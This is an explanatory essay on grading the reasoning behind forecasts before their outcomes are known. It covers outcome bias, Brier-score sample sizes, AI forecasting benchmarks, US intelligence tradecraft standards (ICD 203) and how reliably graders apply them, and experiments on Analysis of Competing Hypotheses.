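# Evaluating the soundness of AI reasoning before the results are known

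## Why grade the reasoning instead of waiting for the outcome?

Outcome scoring assesses a judgment about the future by comparing it with what happened. Process grading ignores the outcome and scores the soundness of the reasoning in the rationale, the written explanation that comes with a forecast or a piece of advice. The process grader can be a person, a rubric or an AI model. US intelligence agencies already hold their analysts to written standards of reasoning, in Intelligence Community Directive 203. Process grading now matters for AI systems too, because people ask them for long-horizon judgments, whose outcomes will be known only after years or never.

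Suppose a health ministry has to decide this spring whether to pay for a reserve vaccine plant. It asks an AI system for the probability that a pandemic will kill more than ten million people before the end of 2041, and the system answers 12%. Unless such a pandemic happens sooner, the question won't resolve for fifteen years, and nobody can score the answer until it does. By then the ministry will have long since made its decision, and the AI system will have had many successors, so the score will apply to a product that nobody uses any more.

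Waiting also slows down learning. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) points out that a forecaster of distant events gets few chances to predict, check and improve, and that habits that work over short periods, such as expecting things to change slowly, may mislead over long ones. Old forecasts help less than one might hope. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* searched past long-range exercises and found predictions too vague to score and forecasters who rarely put a number on their confidence.

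### What one outcome can show

Even in 2041 the ministry would learn little from its one answer. A 12% forecast of a pandemic is compatible with either outcome. If a rival system had forecast 30% and no pandemic came, the first system would look better, although 30% may have been the right forecast in 2026.

People still judge decisions by their results, a habit psychologists call outcome bias. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 undergraduates to rate the quality of thinking behind each of fifteen medical decisions, from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a physician decided to perform heart surgery on a 55-year-old man. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated this decision twice, far apart in the list, once after the operation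 succeeded and once after the patient died. The physician knew the same things in both versions, but the average rating was 0.85 after the success and −0.05 after the death.

When the researchers asked eight of the students afterwards, seven said that outcomes should not count and one was unsure, but those seven had shown the bias anyway. To rule out the possibility that students suspected the physician of knowing something extra, a later experiment in the same paper used gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where there is nothing extra to know. The bias remained, and ratings of a choice even dropped when the option not taken would have paid more. Twenty students is a small sample, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered replication of the first experiment with 692 people, also found that outcomes affected how people rated decisions.

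Baron and Hershey describe two cases in which an outcome is fair evidence about the quality of a decision. If the judge doesn't know what the decision maker knew, a bad result suggests that there were warning signs to see. And over a series of similar decisions, people can learn the underlying probabilities from the results. Neither case applies to a single decision when the judge knows everything the decision maker knew. Someone grading reasoning should therefore not know the outcome, since that knowledge alone can move a rating by almost a full point on a seven-point scale. An AI grader can have the same problem if its training data contain the result.

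### How many outcomes it takes

Outcome scoring needs a series of forecasts and a rule for scoring them. The usual rule is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) applies this rule to 3,000 resolved questions from the betting site Polymarket. Researchers average the score over questions, and lower is better. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

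The Brier score is hard to game. If the true probability of an event is q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term comes from the randomness of the event, which no forecaster can remove. The first term is zero only when p equals q, so a forecaster does best on average by reporting an honest belief, as *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) proves.

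A good score depends partly on calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Calibration alone is not enough. Suppose 30% of the events in a set of questions happen. A forecaster who says 30% every time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21, but cannot tell a likely event from an unlikely one. A second forecaster splits the same questions into two equal groups, says 10% for one and 50% for the other, and is right about both frequencies. This forecaster scores 0.17, and the improvement comes entirely from sorting the questions.

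How many resolved questions does it take to tell a better forecaster from a worse one? Suppose every event has a true probability of 0.8. Forecaster A always says 0.8, and forecaster B always says 0.6.

| | Score if the event happens (80% of the time) | Score if it does not (20% of the time) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A says 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| B says 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
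| A's advantage | 0.12 | −0.28 | 0.04 |

On any single question, B has a one-in-five chance of scoring better than A, who knows the true probability. A's advantage on each question is either 0.12 or −0.28, with an average of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.16. (The general formula for the variance, from Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, is 4q(1 − q)(b − p)², where q is the true probability and b and p are the two forecasts.) Over n independent questions, the standard error of the average advantage is 0.16 divided by the square root of n, so it takes 64 questions for the expected gap of 0.04 to equal two standard errors.

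With only 64 questions, A's measured lead will fall short of two standard errors about half the time by chance. Detecting the difference four times in five, with a one-sided test at the 5% level, takes about 99 questions. B is a rather bad forecaster, off by 20 percentage points on every question, which makes the difference easier to detect. Good forecasters have only small edges over a market price, and Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that it takes about 350 resolved predictions to detect an advantage of 0.02 and about 1,400 to detect 0.01.

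Simulations show the same thing. *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world*, published in the forecasting platform Metaculus's journal, compares a forecaster who always knows the true probability with others whose forecasts contain random noise. In a contest of 50 questions, the noisiest forecaster beat the perfect one about 8% of the time, and one with half as much noise did so about 24% of the time. With 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, a significance test detected the difference in fewer than half of the runs.

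If the health ministry put 64 fifteen-year questions to its AI system on the same day, one large war or technological leap could push dozens of the answers in the same direction. Related questions carry less information than independent ones, so the ministry might need several hundred, and it would still have to wait until 2041 for the outcomes.

### How good AI forecasters are now

Questions that resolve within weeks or months do not have this problem, and the best AI systems now forecast them about as well as the best people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) makes the most prominent claim to that effect. On ForecastBench, the institute's ongoing benchmark, several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, who are people with exceptional records in forecasting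 tournaments. The leading system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the median superforecaster on the questions that the institute takes from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

The comparison has weaknesses. The human forecasts date from 2024, and the institute bridges the gap with an extrapolation that it says becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services and so has a stake in the matter, adds in its reply, *Not So Fast*, that those forecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are much of what makes superforecasters good. The reply also raises the problem of copying, since forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, correlated 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that, of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by 11 August 2026, none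 with enough resolved market questions had beaten the price it received, after a correction for that many tests. Because this includes the superforecaster median, the finding is more a reason to doubt that these questions measure independent judgment in anyone than an argument against AI.

Metaculus avoids the stale baseline by recruiting professional forecasters for each tournament and hiding their forecasts from the bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led a team of the best bots by 20 points per question, on a scale where zero is a draw. By spring 2026 the lead was 1.25 points. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that it has since shrunk to 0.26 points, which is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935), although four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot. Good Judgment had cited the professionals' wins "by a large margin"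 as evidence for the human side, but the 2026 rounds no longer show such a margin.

These tournaments also illustrate the arithmetic in the last few paragraphs. The spring comparison used 99 shared questions, and the 95% confidence interval for the bots' score ran from −4.87 to 2.37. Metaculus warned readers not to interpret this as a tie, since 99 questions were too few to establish one.

Some sceptics have changed their minds. De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best people, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he considers them close. Still, the evidence covers a particular kind of question. The spring tournament asked about events due by May, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) accepts that AI equals or beats top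 human forecasters on traditional questions, but lists as open how far this skill carries over to conditional questions (if the ministry builds the plant, how many fewer people will die?), questions of cause and effect, and the progress of AI itself. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found the AI systems of the time significantly worse on conditional questions. There is much less evidence on whether skill at forecasting months ahead extends to fifteen years.

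### Why keep the rationale

The ministry can check the rationale for a 12% estimate before the outcome is known, whereas the number alone gives it nothing to examine. If the rationale rests on a count of past pandemics, an epidemiologist can recount them right away. If it assumes that vaccines will take a year to develop, the ministry can ask how the estimate would change if they took three months, and can revise it in 2030 if the assumption fails.

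A rationale can also show where a number came from. Good Judgment describes a test in which the *Financial Times* compared an AI forecasting system with the market and with superforecasters on US interest-rate decisions. The system did about as well as the market because, as its rationale for the April 2026 meeting showed, it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". A reader could learn from this rationale, but not from the probability alone, that the forecast adds little to the market price and that the same method would work poorly on a fifteen-year question with no market to consult.

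Developers can ask for rationales in a form that makes such checks easier. The standard prompt for Metaculus's own bots requires them, before giving a probability, to state the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, a scenario that ends in "no" and one that ends in "yes". After a question resolves, researchers can search the stored rationales for features associated with accuracy, as they have done with human tournament forecasters. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov built their benchmark so that AI agents can publish their full reasoning for this kind of analysis.

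A rationale may read well and have little to do with the forecast. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI agents can reach conclusions that their preceding steps do not support, and that this is particularly hard to detect in forecasting because nobody knows the right answer at the time. Rationales are easy to keep, but how much to trust a grade of one depends on how closely such grades are related to accuracy.

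### Three claims about a grade

If the ministry hired two graders to mark whether each rationale starts from a base rate (how often similar events have happened before), saying that their marks "work" could mean any of three things.

- **Reliability:** the graders give the same rationale the same mark. Testing this takes only a second grading of the same texts.
- **Criterion validity:** forecasts with better marks turn out to be more accurate. Testing this takes resolved forecasts, and plenty of them.
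- **Causation:** making a forecaster start from a base rate makes the forecasts more accurate. Testing this takes an experiment in which some forecasters, chosen at random, have to do it and others do not.

Reliability is the easiest to establish and the least informative. Two graders would agree almost perfectly on the number of words in a rationale, even though the word count might have no connection with accuracy. Very poor agreement is still a problem, because a score that changes with the grader cannot track anything closely.

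A feature of a rationale can have criterion validity without making the forecast more accurate. Careful forecasters may mention base rates and also read more and check their sums, and their accuracy may come from the reading. An AI system told to open every rationale with a base rate could comply and forecast exactly as before. For this reason, Metaculus passes on the builder's description of the bot that won its spring tournament, which ran several research processes in parallel, but declines to treat any part of it as the cause of the win. Criterion validity is enough for the ministry to choose between two finished forecasts, but a developer who wants to train an AI system on the grades, or write rules for how it should reason, needs causation as well.

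Criterion validity is also hard to measure, because luck distorts the test of the grader as well as the outcome scores. If a grader could always tell forecaster A's work from forecaster B's, its grades on an equal mix of their forecasts would still correlate with the Brier scores of the individual forecasts at a magnitude of only 0.11, since chance moves each score far more than the difference in skill does. With many forecasters of each type, each scored on a separate set of 64 questions, the same grader would reach 0.67. A correlation of 0.1 between grades and accuracy can therefore come from an excellent grader or a mediocre one, depending on how many outcomes each score is based on.

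## What do intelligence standards ask of an analysis, and do graders agree?

US intelligence agencies began to grade their analysts' reasoning after two failures. They did not foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001, and in October 2002 they jointly concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, which nobody ever found. According to a review on the CIA's website, the Iraq analysis relied heavily on untested assumptions and on information from before late 1998. In July 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee blamed failures "particularly in analytical trade craft", according to PBS NewsHour's *Panel Criticizes CIA for Incorrect Iraq Intelligence* (2004). Tradecraft is the agencies' word for the methods of good analysis.

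Some scholars think this put the blame in the wrong place. In *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman review the argument that policymakers and bureaucratic politics did more damage than analysts did. One example where better tradecraft would not have helped is Curve Ball, the main source for the claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons plants. When the only US intelligence official who had met him raised doubts about him, the deputy chief of the CIA's Iraq task force replied that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curve Ball said".

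In the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, Congress called for checks on whether intelligence analysts describe their sources, express uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives. The new Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) turned these requirements into Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203 in 2007 and replaced the text in 2015. The current version, *Analytic Standards*, requires analysis to be objective, independent of politics, timely and based on all available sources, and to follow nine tradecraft standards.

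Each agency has to evaluate its own products against the directive. ODNI also evaluates products from all the agencies and reports the findings to Congress. Its ombuds hears analysts' complaints about bias or political pressure. ODNI's evaluators use a 26-page rating scale that is not public. Van Gelder studied it as a member of SWARM, a University of Melbourne research project, and describes the procedure in a blog post. Two raters mark a product from poor (0) to excellent (3) on nearly every standard, add comments and agree on a verdict, which a third rater then checks.

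### The nine standards on one passage

Suppose the health ministry from the previous section, still deciding whether to pay for a reserve vaccine plant, receives this assessment of an invented neighbouring country:

> Norland will probably ban vaccine exports before the end of 2028. An official in its health ministry told us that the government drafted a ban in March, so Norland clearly intends to keep its vaccines at home. The draft could be a bargaining tool in the trade dispute with its suppliers, but that dispute ended in January. A ban would leave our hospitals without new vaccine for about six months. We have high confidence in this assessment.

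A grader might mark it like this:

| Standard | What the grader would notice | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of sources and methods | The source's workplace is there, but not how the source knows about the draft or might gain from leaking it | Down |
| Uncertainty | "Probably" is an approved term, but nothing explains the high confidence | Down |
| Facts separate from assumptions and judgments | The draft is information from a source; "clearly intends" is a judgment in the same sentence | Down |
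| Alternatives | There is a rival explanation and a reason to doubt it | Up |
| Relevance to the reader | The ministry learns what a ban would do to its hospitals | Up |
| Clear and logical argument | The main point comes first, but drafting a ban is a long way from imposing one | Mixed |
| Change from earlier judgments | Nothing indicates whether this is a new view | Down |
| Accuracy | The analyst commits to an event, a date and a likelihood | Up |
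| Visuals where appropriate | There are none, and such a short text needs none | Neutral |

The directive defines "probably" as a 55 to 80% chance. It also distinguishes likelihood, which is about the event, from confidence, which is about the basis for the judgment. Analysts may not put both in one sentence, and the passage does not combine them.

Despite its name, a grader can apply the accuracy standard on the day of publication, without knowing how Norland behaves in 2028. The standard requires analysts to make the most accurate judgment the information allows, state it clearly and not avoid difficult calls for fear of being wrong. The rating scale's three levels for this standard are "unclear", "conditioned" and "unconditioned".

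The standards on alternatives, logical argument and separating facts from judgments mostly concern reasoning. So does the standard on explaining uncertainty, although the choice of approved words is a matter of presentation. The standards on relevance, visuals and comparison with earlier judgments have more to do with what the reader needs. Sourcing is harder to place because graders mark how well the analyst describes the sources, so an analyst with one weak source can earn full marks by describing it honestly.

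The Norland analyst could also raise most of the low marks without changing the forecast. The analyst could add a sentence on how the official saw the draft, lower the confidence level and give a reason, and note that this is the first assessment of the subject. The probability would still be 55 to 80%, and the forecast would be just as accurate as before. The document would be more useful to the ministry, which could see how much depends on one official.

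### Three assumptions behind the directive

Marcoci and colleagues argue that ICD 203 can improve analysis only if graders can apply its standards consistently, the standards capture good reasoning, and good reasoning leads to accurate judgments. They quote the psychologists Tetlock and Mellers, who called the intelligence agencies' faith in the link between standards and accuracy a "massive institutional bet".

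The researchers tested the first two assumptions with 27 reports from SWARM, which was building an online platform for group reasoning. The reports answered invented intelligence problems that included all the information needed to solve them. In the first experiment, 41 postgraduate students spent about half an hour with a simplified version of the official scale and then graded one or two reports each, so every report had three graders. Agreement was low, with an intraclass correlation of 0.29. This statistic normally runs from 0 to 1 and estimates the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the reports rather than between the graders.

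In the second experiment, 36 other students first spent 45 minutes in small groups agreeing on marks for a practice report. The intraclass correlation was 0.61 for the ten reports with three graders. Two graders of the same report now differed by an average of 4.1 points out of 24, compared with 5.6 before the training.

That is encouraging, but the study's design favored finding an improvement. The researchers had chosen the reports that produced the least agreement the first time, so some improvement was likely by chance. The people who graded a report had also trained together, and may have picked up one another's grading habits as well as learning the scale. With so few reports, the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.10 to 0.89. Training did not bring graders closer on every standard, and they still disagreed substantially about sources, accuracy and logical argument, which matter more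 to the soundness of an analysis than its charts do.

To test whether the scale measures good reasoning, the researchers compared the students' marks with ratings by members of the SWARM team, who knew the problems well. The correlation was 0.29 without training and 0.61 with it. These figures match the two agreement figures by coincidence. The result shows that trained novices using the scale reach roughly the same verdicts as more experienced people using their own judgment. But the correlation would also be high if both groups liked the same kind of report for bad reasons.

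Marcoci and colleagues did not test whether good reasoning leads to accurate judgments, the question the health ministry cares about most, and left it for later work. They cite the historian Richard Immerman's remark that a small set of studies had found a correlation between outstanding tradecraft and accuracy, but they could not obtain those studies.

### What more graders can fix

SWARM followed this with a larger test of reliability, which van Gelder discusses. After two hours of training, fifteen raters experienced in marking essays graded 64 reports on four hypothetical intelligence problems. The intraclass correlation for a single rater was 0.37, which is poor by the usual convention (under 0.40). It rose to 0.61, which is good, for the average of three raters, and to 0.90 for the average of all fifteen. The researchers therefore advised using at least three raters and treating a single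 rater's verdict with extreme caution.

Dropping the standard on visuals also raised the figure for three raters to 0.76, almost as large a gain as adding three more raters would have given. Raters could not agree on how to mark the visuals in reports of this kind, so that part of the score was mostly noise.

The gain from averaging follows from a formula known as Spearman-Brown. Suppose each rater's score is the sum of something all raters respond to in the report and an error of the rater's own. If the correlation between two raters is *r*, the common part makes up a share *r* of the variance and the errors make up 1 − *r*. Averaging *k* raters leaves the common part alone and divides the error variance by *k*, so the reliability of the average is

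*R* = *r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*) = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

If single raters correlate at 0.33, the formula gives a combined reliability of 0.99/1.66, or about 0.60, for three raters and 3.30/3.97, or about 0.83, for ten. It also fits the SWARM data well. From a single-rater figure of 0.37, it predicts 0.63 for three raters and 0.90 for fifteen.

Unreliable grading weakens the correlation a study can observe between grades and accuracy. If grades free of grader error would correlate with accuracy at 0.5, the observed correlation is 0.5 times the square root of the reliability. That comes to 0.29 with one grader, 0.39 with three and 0.46 with ten. A study that relies on single graders could miss a useful relationship between reasoning and accuracy.

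Averaging doesn't reduce errors that the raters share. Suppose all ten give two extra points to any report with neat headings. Their average includes the full two points, and their agreement about headings raises the correlation between their scores. The formula counts this as agreement about quality. Training can make the problem worse, because a group that learns the same mistaken rule will look more reliable than an untrained group.

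There was some sign of this among the fifteen raters. In a discussion afterwards, some complained that the scale encouraged box-ticking, because a report earned marks for including a feature, with too little regard for its quality. A report could earn credit for separating facts from judgments just by putting them under different headings.

### Objections to the official scale, and the case for it

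Van Gelder's main worry is validity. To judge whether an analyst has properly separated information from assumptions, a rater has to identify the assumptions, which can be hard. A tired rater may instead just look for signs that the analyst has tried. Checking the scale for this problem would require an independent measure of quality, which doesn't exist for real intelligence products.

The standards also divide the subject awkwardly. One covers the description of both sources and methods, although a report can describe its sources carefully and ignore its methods. Others overlap, such as those for logic and for the analysis of alternatives. Much intelligence work consists of finding the best explanation for some evidence, which means comparing it with other explanations, so a grader can hardly mark the logic without marking the alternatives again.

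Adding up the marks can also hide a serious flaw. On eight standards with a maximum of 3 points each, a report with hopeless logic and full marks elsewhere would get 21 out of 24. Multiplying the marks would give it zero, but would also give zero to a brilliant report with poor charts. Van Gelder favours something closer to a rule, such as requiring excellent logic for an excellent overall rating, though somebody would still have to choose the rules. The way marks are combined also affects how much graders agree. When Marcoci and colleagues gave evidence and reasoning more weight than communication, agreement in their first experiment fell from 0.29 to about zero.

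The scale is also slow to use, because raters must confirm that every good quality is present. An experienced reader might reach a verdict faster by looking for serious faults. Van Gelder thinks the guidance gives novices too little help and hinders experts.

Even so, van Gelder says the scale draws on decades of knowledge about what matters in intelligence writing. Authors get specific feedback from it, which a single overall impression does not provide, and the official procedure already uses three people. Marcoci and colleagues add that critics expect too much of the scale, since no checklist could prevent every strategic surprise and a modest improvement is still worth having. This seems to me a good defence of the scale as an editing tool, but a weaker defence of using its marks to decide which forecast to believe.

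### One assessment, three verdicts

At the end of 2016 the CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA) completed an assessment of Russian interference in that year's US presidential election, and an unclassified version followed in January 2017. The agencies judged that Vladimir Putin wanted to undermine faith in American democracy, damage Hillary Clinton and help Donald Trump win. Most of the later argument was about whether he wanted to help Trump. The CIA and FBI had high confidence that Putin "aspired" to do so, while the NSA had only moderate confidence.

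The Senate Intelligence Committee reviewed the assessment and found in April 2020 that it "reflects proper analytic tradecraft" and that the difference in confidence levels was justified (Office of Senator Warner, 2020). The committee also looked into the Steele dossier, a collection of unverified claims about Trump and Russia that the FBI wanted to include in the assessment. In committee interviews and hearings, officials testified that they had put a summary of the dossier in an annex and had not used it for their judgments.

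The CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025) reached a more mixed verdict. It called much of the tradecraft "robust" and the overall assessment "defensible", and noted that the assessment cited 173 intelligence reports. But it found that the judgment about helping Trump did not merit high confidence. The assessment's own annex tied high confidence to good information from multiple sources, but for this judgment the assessment emphasised a single report, left out credible reporting that Putin was more ambivalent, and explored no alternatives. The dossier was in an annex, but the main text cited it as support for the judgment.

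The harshest criticism came from the House Intelligence Committee's *Majority Staff Report on the Intelligence Community Assessment (ICA)* (2025), which Republican staff had begun in 2017. The committee had already said publicly, as quoted in The Washington Times (2018), that most of the analysis held up but that the judgments on Putin's intentions "did not employ proper analytic tradecraft". According to the full report, as quoted in RealClearInvestigations' *How Obama Admin Turned Unverifiable Report Into Russiagate Dynamite* (2025), the high-confidence judgment rested on "one opinion about a text fragment with uncertain meaning". In the staff's view, failing to discuss other readings violated ICD 203.

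The reviewers agreed on more than their headlines suggest. All accepted most of the assessment, and both 2025 releases criticised the lack of alternatives. They differed on the disputed fragment. The CIA reviewers acknowledged that it was ambiguous, and one official remarked that "five people read it five ways". But after checking the raw intelligence, the reviewers found the authors' reading the most consistent with it.

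Politics makes this a poor test of the standards alone. John Ratcliffe, Trump's appointee as CIA director, commissioned the CIA review, and one party's staff wrote the House report. The House Intelligence Committee Democrats' *Memo on DNI and HPSCI report* disputes claims about the assessment and cites the CIA review in its support. The reviews also differed in scope, since the CIA team concentrated on the most contested judgment. Still, no outcome will ever settle what Putin wanted in 2016, so judgments about it can only be graded on their reasoning. The reviewers could most easily make a checkable case where the rule was concrete, as with the number of sources behind "high confidence". There was far more room for disagreement about whether the tradecraft as a whole was "proper".

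### A scorecard for AI systems

*Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (Blasch, Sung and Nguyen, 2021) adapts ICD 203 to AI with a scorecard, MAST, that rates a system from 0 to 3 on each of the nine standards. A program that summarises news reports would score well on separating facts from judgments if it linked each summary to the reports behind it, but badly on analysis of alternatives if it offered a single summary of noisy, incomplete data. The paper illustrates the scorecard with three hypothetical examples and does not test whether high-scoring systems give better answers.

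*Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (Salehi, Ba and colleagues, 2023) is the first published validation of MAST. The researchers built two AI tools, each with one version designed to score high on MAST and another designed to score low, and had 177 professionals use them. Most were airport security officers, who had to decide whether two photographs showed the same person. The high-scoring version of their tool displayed the AI's confidence and offered further details, among other additions.

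The officers gave this version a higher MAST rating, 26.5 against 21.0 on a scale from 9 to 36, and trusted it more on one of two questionnaires. Across both versions, those who gave higher MAST ratings also reported more trust. But the two groups were almost equally accurate (77% against 75%, p = 0.097), and the group with the high-scoring version took about two seconds longer per decision. The AI was right on only about 60% of the difficult pairs, so trusting it more was not obviously good.

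The other tool helped intelligence analysts search documents and write a short report on the cause of a fictional terrorist threat. Researchers scored the reports against the known solution. Analysts who used the high-scoring version of the tool did slightly worse on average (2.82 against 3.33), but with only 23 analysts the difference could easily be due to chance.

The study measured performance, but it validated only the link between MAST and trust. Even that link is less impressive than it looks, because the same people filled in the MAST ratings and the trust questionnaires in one sitting, and anyone who liked the tool would tend to score it well on both. Salehi and colleagues caution that higher MAST ratings may not translate into better performance by people and AI working together.

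## Does following a prescribed method make judgments more accurate?

ICD 203 lists qualities that a finished analysis should have, while a structured analytic technique prescribes steps for producing one. If following the steps reliably led to better answers, grading the process would be much easier, because anyone can check whether an analyst has filled in a form. Researchers can also test a technique directly in a randomised experiment.

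Training programmes for US analysts widely adopted these techniques after the reform act of 2004. One of the best known is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which the CIA analyst Richards Heuer devised to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and trust evidence for what one already believes. Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* calls it a "surprisingly effective, proven process". A 2009 US government primer also called it highly effective, but cited no evidence.

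### How ACH works

As trainers now teach it, ACH has eight steps:

1. List the hypotheses, which should exclude one another and cover every possibility.
2. List the significant evidence.
3. Draw a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence. Go along each row and rate how consistent the evidence is with each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent).
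4. Remove any evidence that doesn't help to tell the hypotheses apart.
5. Add up the negative ratings for each hypothesis and ignore the positive ones. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks first.
6. Check whether the ranking would change if a few critical pieces of evidence meant something else.
7. Report the conclusions.
8. Name future events that would support or undermine them.

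Suppose the health ministry's analyst has two hypotheses about Norland's draft ban on vaccine exports. Hypothesis A is that Norland means to impose the ban, and hypothesis B is that the draft is only a bargaining tool. The last three columns give invented estimates of how likely each piece of evidence would be if A were true and if B were true, and the ratio of the two. These columns are not part of ACH.

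| Evidence | Rating for A | Rating for B | Likelihood if A | Likelihood if B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norland has hired export inspectors | 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.80 |
| It is building extra vaccine storage | 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.80 |
| Ministers have discussed the draft in public | 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.29 |
| Next year's budget assumes lower export income | 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.80 |
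| Norland signed a new export contract last week | −2 | −1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.33 |

Hypothesis A has an inconsistency score of −2 and hypothesis B has −1, so an analyst using ACH would rank B first. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities from evidence, gives a different answer. It multiplies the prior odds (the odds before seeing the evidence) by the ratio for each piece of evidence, assuming the pieces are independent under each hypothesis. Here the ratios multiply to 2.5, so if A and B were equally likely at the start, A is now 2.5 times as likely as B, with a probability of 71%.

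The two methods disagree because ACH leaves out the four pieces of evidence that support A. Heuer's reason for this was that people often count evidence in favour of a hypothesis without noticing that it fits the alternatives just as well. If the inspectors, the storage, the public discussion and the budget were all just as likely under B, their ratios would be 1 and only the contract would affect the result, favouring B. But step 4 is already meant to remove such evidence, so step 5 discards evidence that does help distinguish the hypotheses.

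ACH also leaves out prior probabilities. Suppose that only one in five governments that draft such bans goes on to impose them. The prior odds of A are then 1 to 4, and the evidence raises them to 2.5 to 4, so A has a probability of 38%. B is now more likely, as ACH concluded, but only because of the low base rate. The scores in the matrix would be −2 and −1 whatever the base rate was.

The rating scale can also lead analysts who agree about the evidence to different conclusions. Suppose three analysts agree that five pieces of evidence count mildly against hypothesis A and that three others count more strongly against hypothesis B. All three rate each mild piece −1, so A scores −5. They differ only in how readily they use −2. The first analyst gives −2 to all three of the stronger pieces, so B scores −6 and A ranks first. The second gives −2 to two of them and −1 to the other, so the hypotheses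 tie at −5. The third gives all of them −1, so B scores −3 and ranks first.

### Fifty analysts and four tribes

These flaws are theoretical, and a flawed procedure can still be better than unaided judgment. *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) describes an experiment with 50 analysts in training at a UK intelligence organisation. The researchers randomly assigned 25 of them to take a half-day course in ACH and then use it. The other 25 took the course only after the experiment.

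The task concerned a man from an invented region with four tribes: Acanda (5% of the population), Bango (20%), Conda (30%) and Dengo (45%). The analysts learned how common twelve characteristics were in each tribe, such as speaking a certain language or wearing traditional clothing, and which of them the man had. They then gave the probability that he belonged to each tribe. The task supplied every number, so Bayes' rule gives a correct answer if we again treat the characteristics as independent: 46% for Conda, 31% for Dengo, 15% for Bango and 8% for Acanda.

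In a study published in 2018, the probabilities given by analysts who used ACH were off by an average of 26 percentage points, compared with 21 for the control group and 33 for random numbers. The control group's advantage over the ACH group, 0.43 standard deviations, could be due to chance (p = .14). ACH also did not clearly help analysts rank the hypotheses, which some proponents say is its purpose, rather than producing probabilities. The average correlation between an analyst's ranking and the correct one was 0.29 with ACH and 0.24 without it.

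Much of the error came from analysts giving four probabilities that should have summed to 100% but did not. The average total was 177% in the ACH group and 154% in the control group. When the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to sum to 100%, the difference in accuracy between the groups almost disappeared.

ACH did help analysts recognize useful evidence. The analysts rated how useful each characteristic was for identifying the tribe, and the researchers compared these ratings with a mathematical measure of usefulness. The average correlation was 0.68 in the ACH group and 0.17 in the control group, a very large difference. Yet the ACH users were no more accurate. In the control group, people who were better at spotting useful evidence also gave better probabilities (a correlation of −0.42 with error), but in the ACH group the link was close to zero (−0.10). Working along the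 rows may make analysts think carefully about each piece of evidence, but the scoring rule may then combine the pieces badly. The researchers had not predicted this pattern, and it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

With two groups of 25 people, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large. The confidence interval, which is more informative than the p-value, runs from an advantage of 0.02 for ACH to a disadvantage of 0.11, so a small benefit remains possible on this task but a large one is unlikely.

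The study also used only one artificial task, and the analysts averaged only 14 months' experience. Dhami and her co-authors argue that a method that fails when every number is available is unlikely to work on problems with less complete information. That is plausible but not certain. Real analysts often go wrong by overlooking a hypothesis, but this task named all four, so the first step of ACH, listing the hypotheses, could not help. The control group also had some guidance, since it was asked to give the most diagnostic evidence and its reasons for rejecting alternatives.

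### Better-looking work, the same answers

Dhami and colleagues also used the analysts' written work to code what each one had done. Some counts leave out analysts whose notes had too little detail to code.

| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all twelve pieces of evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how well the evidence separates the hypotheses | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
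| Tested whether the conclusion depended on an assumption | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

A process grader who gave marks for the first three rows would rate the ACH group's work much higher than the control group's, but those marks would not show which group was more often right. A grader who looked for base rates would prefer the control group's work. The grade depends on which practices the grader rewards, and an analyst can learn several of them in half a day without becoming more accurate.

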